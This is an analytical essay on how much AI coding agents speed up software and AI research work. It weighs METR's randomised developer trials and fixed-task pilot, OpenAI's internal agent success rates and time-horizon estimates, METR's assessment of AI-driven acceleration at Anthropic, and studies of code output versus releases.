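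The developers' comments are consistent with this. One had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as when a developer saves a change) and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own project. A third said no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

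The evidence on large repositories is weaker. One developer complained that the AI made odd changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another blamed failed edits on the size of a file. In both cases the AI had access to the code but handled it badly, so the problem was a lack of skill more than of information. Because the trial concentrated on large, mature projects, it could not show whether AI would have done better in small ones.

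Developers rejected more than half of what Cursor's AI produced, according to usage data from 13 of them. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then threw away its code and wrote their own by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Some of these repairs concerned a project's conventions and style, and others concerned faults that would need repair in any project. Becker and colleagues do not report how many there were of each kind, so we can't tell from the 44% figure how often context was the problem.

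In the clearest example of missing context, one developer explained that people on the project know what data will pass through a piece of code, and that a particular line has to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The AI had neither piece of information, and the developer found this sort of thing very hard to explain to it. Another developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place.

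These comments describe the kind of knowledge that METR's definition of context covers. But the researchers didn't measure how much time the developers lost when the AI lacked this knowledge. They also often asked leading questions to follow up on a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answers.

### Why the trial does not isolate context

METR's trial involved work that depended more on context than the task in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in their results to missing context alone.

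| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June 2022 | February–June 2025 |
| People | Freelancers with about six years of coding experience | Contributors with about five years on the same project |
| Main tool | GitHub Copilot | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Work | The same new program for everyone | The developers' own issues in large, old projects |
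| Standard | 12 visible tests | Usually a review by another developer |
| Pay | Up to $160, with more for faster work | $150 an hour |
| Change in time | −56% | +19% |

Differences in how people used the tools might explain the reversal. Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed, whereas Cursor's agent could edit several files at once and leave the developer with a lot to check. Model quality can't explain the reversal, since METR's developers had much stronger AI.

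The type of task could also matter for reasons unrelated to context. Becker and colleagues point out that a simple HTTP server probably resembles many programs in a model's training data. That resemblance, rather than the completeness of the instructions, may be why a model can write one well.

Three other studies listed by Becker and colleagues fit the context explanation poorly. They covered experienced developers working on real projects they knew well, and found that AI raised output by 26%, 37% and 55%. The studies used measures of output that AI can inflate, such as lines of code. But if the gains were real, AI helped even developers who were working on familiar projects.

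A better test would give the same issues to maintainers and to capable outsiders, with and without AI. If the AI's lack of project knowledge is the main problem, giving it that knowledge in writing should reduce the slowdown. Researchers could test this by giving the AI project notes for a random half of the issues where its use is allowed.

The trial also does not measure what an agent could do alone. In METR's 2025 review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent wrote code that worked but was not ready to merge. Such an agent could still save time for a developer willing to finish its work, or waste the time of one who would have written the code faster without it.

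### How much weight the 19% can bear

The trial covered only 16 developers, all of one kind. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI did speed up some of them. Developers who depended heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part, since they would have had to do about half their issues without it.

The issues were real but not entirely typical. Developers said the issues were smaller than their usual work because of the two-hour limit. They were probably also better defined. The trial excluded reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, where context may matter even more.

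Developers who had used Cursor before showed a similar slowdown to those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes inexperience with the tool a less likely explanation for the slowdown, but doesn't rule it out. Only seven of the 16 developers (44%) had used Cursor before, and 50 hours may not be long enough to learn when not to use AI.

The developers also knew they were in an experiment, and several said this had led them to use AI when it did not help. The slowdown was somewhat greater for those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible, but Becker and colleagues found no clear effect.

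Time may also be an incomplete measure of how AI affected the developers' work. Issues where AI was allowed had 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, which could mean more tests and features, or wordier code. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably prefer to spend 70 minutes on a task instead of 60 if the work is easier.

Participants' accounts are more useful as evidence of what they saw, such as the AI putting a change in the wrong file, than of how much time AI saved. To say that AI saved a fifth of the time, a developer has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and the developers as a group misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

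### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a similar design. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new data were an unreliable measure of the effect of AI.

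| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later estimate is clearly different from zero, but the change since the original trial is easier to detect. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82. That fall is about 2.3 times its standard error if all the intervals are at the 95% level and the two estimates are independent. They are not fully independent, because the ten returning developers also contributed to the original estimate, but the shift is probably more than chance.

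The new developers' projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where a maintainer's private knowledge should matter less. If the context explanation is right, AI should have helped these developers more than the returning ones, but their estimated time saving was smaller. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is at most weak evidence against the explanation, though the trial doesn't support it either.

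METR thinks the real saving was probably larger than these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could help finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

The result is biased if developers hold back issues that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten issues, each taking two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and halves the time for the other three, so it would save three of the 20 hours, or 15%. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will find that AI saves no time.

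METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept a ban on AI. METR thinks the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

An outside analysis of METR's data fits the idea that developers held back the most promising tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers' expectations were even this predictive for the tasks they held back, AI would probably have saved more time than average on those tasks.

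Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers failed to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look quicker than it was. Some also said that the quality of their work, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they had AI. AI would look more helpful than it was if developers worked less carefully with it, and less helpful if they wrote extra tests.

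The time developers spent on an issue had become hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and works on something else during the 40 minutes the agent runs. The issue takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If the same issue takes 50 minutes by hand, AI increases the time by 20% on the first measure and reduces it by 60% on the second.

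METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, a view based partly on its conversations with participants. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase.

Asking people directly does not solve the problem. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt figures that large, including one from the original trial.

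The value AI adds also differs from the time it saves on a fixed list of issues. A developer with AI might spend an hour building a small testing tool that would have taken ten hours by hand, but this doesn't save nine hours if the developer would never have built the tool without AI. In a separate note, METR distinguishes AI's effects on old tasks, on new tasks and on value, and shows that the three can differ greatly.

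### Two models on one fixed task

One remedy is to give everyone the same task instead of letting people choose their own. METR did this in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), where participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further for a particular purpose.) METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

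Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids several of the problems that spoiled the follow-up. Nobody had to work without AI or could hold back a promising task. Counting only active human time also avoids having to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent runs alone.

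But the factor of 1.8 compares one AI model with another and doesn't measure how long the job would take without AI, so it isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown or the later estimates. Two models could differ by a factor of 1.8 even if both made people slower than working by hand.

The figure also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. People often find the big improvements to a slow program early and only small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group gained little after the fourth hour, Fable 5 would have needed only a slightly better result than theirs at 4.4 hours to match their final performance. A large difference in time can therefore correspond to a small difference in the script's speed.

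The pilot lacked most of what made the original trial realistic. Participants did not choose the task from their own work, and they were not working on a project they had known for years. A program can measure a script's running time, as it can the result of METR's benchmark task on graphics-processor code, and such a goal leaves little room for unwritten standards or a colleague's preferences. A model could improve a great deal at this kind of work and still fail to identify which odd-looking lines must stay in a ten-year-old project.

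METR presents the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main publications. The follow-up that began in August 2025 is still METR's latest randomised evidence about developers working on their own issues, since METR's *Notes*, a list of its research notes up to 16 November 2026, includes no newer trial of that kind. For newer tools, much of the evidence comes from company records. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms and found that code review was limiting the gains from agents.

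## Success rates and output recorded inside companies

Employees at AI companies give agents many requests in their ordinary work, and the companies record what happens. Collecting these records doesn't require anyone to give up AI for an experiment or hold back promising tasks. A company can use them to calculate success rates and even a time horizon for its own work.

### From a log of requests to a time horizon

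A company can estimate an agent's time horizon from its request log. It samples requests, estimates how long a person would have needed for each, judges whether the agent succeeded, and fits the same kind of curve that METR fits to benchmark results.

The agent tasks a company records differ from its work as a whole, because employees choose what to hand over. They may keep for themselves the jobs they expect an agent to get wrong and the jobs that take longer to explain than to do.

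Human completion times are harder to get for tasks inside companies than for benchmark tasks, because no person did the work. Estimates also depend on who is assumed to do the task. Maintainers in METR's pull-request experiment were many times faster than contractors, so the same request could count as short or long. Random errors in the estimates put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if the curve's slope, β, is 0.6, but only about 5 minutes if errors have reduced β to 0.4.

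Real requests also come without hidden tests. A model can search the record for signs that the employee used the result or gave up on it, but some sessions end without a clear sign. If 32 of 100 requests clearly succeeded, 38 clearly failed and 30 are uncertain, the success rate without the uncertain ones is 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Under the curve, an agent almost always succeeds on very short tasks. But some real requests are impossible however short they are, because a file doesn't exist or a tool is broken. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, these impossible requests cut the 50% horizon in the example from 60 minutes to 46, and the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 5. If one request in five is impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length.

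### What OpenAI recorded

The first detailed records appeared on 6 September in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of its researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a human would probably have taken. It left out uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

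Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's figure counts an intervention whether the researcher supplied a fact the agent could not have known or corrected a mistake that any good programmer would have avoided.

Agents did well at one kind of work that depends on company knowledge. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were excellent at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main help channel also declined. These declines don't prove that the agents' answers were right. Few outsiders would know these systems, so the agents must have found much of what they needed in the company's code, documents and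 logs.

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the main success rates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

TechRadar describes these as tasks that agents completed without human intervention, but the September report counted some tasks as successes even when humans intervened. If the November rates also include such tasks, and interventions were as common as before, agents completed fewer than 18% of the longer tasks unaided. OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

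Success varied even more between kinds of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar and Infobae with two from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broad and may include others.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
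| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Missing context does not obviously explain this order. Answering a technical question about an internal system requires a lot of company knowledge, yet agents did it well. Writing the code that runs finished models is difficult for any engineer, so the 25% may reflect the agents' lack of skill. Task length could also matter, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing that code.

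The four rates for March and October are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizons. Suppose the tasks in each group take about the middle length on a doubling scale, 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer. The groups are then one doubling apart, and β is the difference between their log odds of success. For October,

β = ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

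| | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.46 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the measured success rates because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

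### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that records like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He puts the 80% horizon at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, which is higher than OpenAI's data imply because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and errors in the agents' tools. The rough estimate above is also 16 minutes but includes no such allowance, so the match is partly a coincidence.

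Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimates from it that the 80% horizon at Google is about nine minutes. He mentions an adjustment only for OpenAI, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

He compares both figures with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizon of a newer model is therefore

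H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀) / 5)

where H₀ and E₀ are the horizon and ECI score of a model METR has measured, and E is the newer model's score. Naam's ratio is H divided by the horizon from the company's records.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon from company records | 16 min | 9 min |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark-based horizon this implies | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio using the four hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview | 15 | 27 |

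The last row avoids extrapolation by using four hours, the 80% horizon Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The 8.8 hours predicted for OpenAI's agents assumes that the link between ECI and task length continues for more than another doubling, and METR's suite has few tasks long enough to check this. Using four hours cuts the OpenAI ratio by more than half. It is still 15, although this compares a benchmark result for one company's model with records of another company's.

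Some forecasts extrapolate much further. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The suite METR described in March 2026 had no tasks over 30 hours, so it could not have tested this directly. Naam also finds that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

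Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The rough estimates for March and October also suggest a growing gap, though less so at the 50% level. If benchmark horizons kept doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, they would have grown about 5.3 times in those seven months. The gap would then have doubled at the 50% level, where OpenAI's horizon grew 2.6 times, and quadrupled at the 80% level.

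A flatter curve explains the difference between the two levels. Agents improved a good deal on long tasks but only slightly on short ones. This could happen if a fixed share of short requests fail for reasons that a better model can't overcome, such as a missing file or an unstated preference.

### Why the recorded horizons are so short

Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Missing context is part of that messiness, but several other things could shorten a recorded horizon.

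The largest of these differences may be whose time is measured. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take skilled outsiders, while a company may estimate how long its own experienced staff would take. Naam acknowledges this and cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce his ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

METR's pull-request experiment suggested that outsiders face a one-time delay of around 80 minutes rather than a fixed multiplier. Adding 80 minutes to the recorded horizons gives 96 minutes at OpenAI and 89 at Google, with ratios of about 5.5 and 4. Either way, most of the apparent gap would disappear. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, and if that human is a competent outsider, the correction should not apply.

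This explanation also overlaps with the one based on missing context. An employee can do the job in 16 minutes because they already know the systems and their history, and an agent that starts without that knowledge has more to do. Using outsiders' times makes the gap look smaller because those times include learning the context.

Ambiguous requests, impossible requests and faulty tools can all lower a success rate. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to account for them, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But a request can be ambiguous because the model lacks context. If a colleague would have understood what "the usual settings" meant, removing that request from the calculation hides a failure caused by missing context.

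A change in the mix of requests can hide or exaggerate progress. For example, an agent might complete 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If researchers give it nine routine tasks for every unfamiliar one, its success rate is 57%. If they grow more ambitious and give it equal numbers of each, the rate falls to 45%, although the agent has not changed. Researchers may also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, which would raise the rate.

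Companies could separate these explanations by repeating some of the recorded work under different conditions.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Ask requesters to add the facts they think the agent lacked, then rerun the failures | Many failures become successes |
| Ambiguous or impossible requests | Give a sample to colleagues of the requester | Colleagues also fail or have to ask |
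| Faulty tools | Repair the tools and rerun the same requests | Success rises without any new information |
| Experts' shorter times | Time employees and outside contractors on the same requests | The gap shrinks when the company uses contractors' times |
| A changing mix of requests | Give the October model the requests from March | Its success rate differs from the one recorded in October |

The first test needs a control in which the company reruns the failures without adding anything, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. The last test requires saved copies of the files as they were in March. It would be close to a private benchmark, with the advantage that employees wrote the requests because they wanted the work done.

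### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's inquiry at another company, Anthropic, suggests that agents contribute more to AI research than their short horizons on everyday requests might imply. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had internal data on models, computing power and code, and conducted about 15 interviews, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes their findings at length.

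METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes its main figure from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. This wider range presumably reflects uncertainty that a confidence interval for a fitted line cannot capture, such as whether the index measures the right abilities.

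METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without its contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but calls its 80% estimate very uncertain.

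Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

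The public evidence is also consistent with a smaller effect. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have produced a one-off jump. Allowing for this, he estimates that the trend is 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up.

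According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's conclusion about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

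A few models also visibly affect the result. Anthropic earlier estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Rodriguez reports that METR still got a factor of around two in nearly every version of the analysis, whichever statistical method it used and whichever benchmarks or models it left out.

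In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't necessarily make the company faster. The developers in METR's first trial had misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

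Like the benchmarks that go into it, the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so a 1.9-fold rise in its growth rate cannot show that agents are getting better at work that depends on an insider's knowledge. Rodriguez notes that the index could overstate or understate progress. Progress on mathematical benchmarks has not sped up much, yet AI systems have begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

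### Frequent failures and faster research

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work. Take the earlier example of a developer who always tries AI first and spends 15 minutes prompting it and checking the result. For a three-hour task and OpenAI's 46% success rate, the expected time is

15 + 0.54 × 180 = 112 minutes

The researcher finishes such tasks about 1.6 times as fast on average, even if failed attempts produce nothing useful. The gain would be smaller if checking took an hour, and negative if the researcher missed serious mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that work that looks finished may need a lot of correction, so checking takes real effort there.

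Researchers can also run agents in parallel while they do other work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest. Each day, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so OpenAI evidently thinks the successes justify paying for the failures too.

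In some research, people expect most attempts to fail. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." A 10% success rate is useful if the researcher can tell which idea worked, but someone who asks an agent to delete a customer's account needs it to succeed the first time.

People also make up for the agents' weaknesses. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. At OpenAI, researchers credited humans with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, though some described developing ideas with Codex for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A person who chooses the question, supplies missing background and discards bad results can get a lot of useful work from an agent that could not do the whole job.

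In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, and the poll does not show how fast they would work in either case.

A success rate measures how individual requests turn out, while METR's factor measures how quickly a whole company improves its models on benchmark-like tasks. The two findings also come from different companies, so nobody has yet shown both at the same one. Anthropic could check whether both hold there by publishing success rates like OpenAI's for the period METR studied.

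### More code than finished software

Counting code and releases avoids having to judge each request. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a note on that figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that research output did not necessarily grow as much, because coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic models, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

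Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. This assumption calls for caution because AI may have made developers' code wordier in METR's first developer trial. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who used AI tools with developers who did not, and traced the gains further through the production process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises the comparison.

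| Stage | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

If a developer's coding activity rose by the full 180% but they released only 30% more software, they would be doing about 2.2 times as much coding per release (2.8 / 1.3). Releases to popular app stores also increased, but downloads and user reviews did not increase as much.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. AI helps most at the start of development, before the stages that people lead. Suppose coding takes half of the work on a release, and reviewing, testing and agreeing on what to ship take the other half. If AI made the coding five times faster, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5 / 5 = 0.6 of the original time, so the team could release at most about 67% more. The gain would be smaller if reviewers had twice as much code to read.

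This fits Chen and Stratton's finding about code review. OpenAI similarly expects that, in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort. Demirer and colleagues think better AI will eventually ease these bottlenecks too.

The counts don't show why the later stages are slow. A reviewer may take an hour to finish with an agent's change because the agent had no information about an old customer agreement, because the code contains an ordinary bug, or because ten other changes arrived the same morning. All three delay the release by the same amount, but only the first results from missing context.

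Developers may also never have meant to release some of the extra code. If AI makes prototypes faster to build, a developer may build three versions and throw two away, which raises coding activity without any failure in review. The lack of extra downloads is even harder to link to context, since the new apps may be competing for the same users.

Records of the review itself would help more. A company could log why reviewers sent each change back, how long they spent on it, and whether they had to supply a fact that the agent could not have found. If ordinary bugs and long queues caused most of the delays, giving agents more context would do little to speed up releases.
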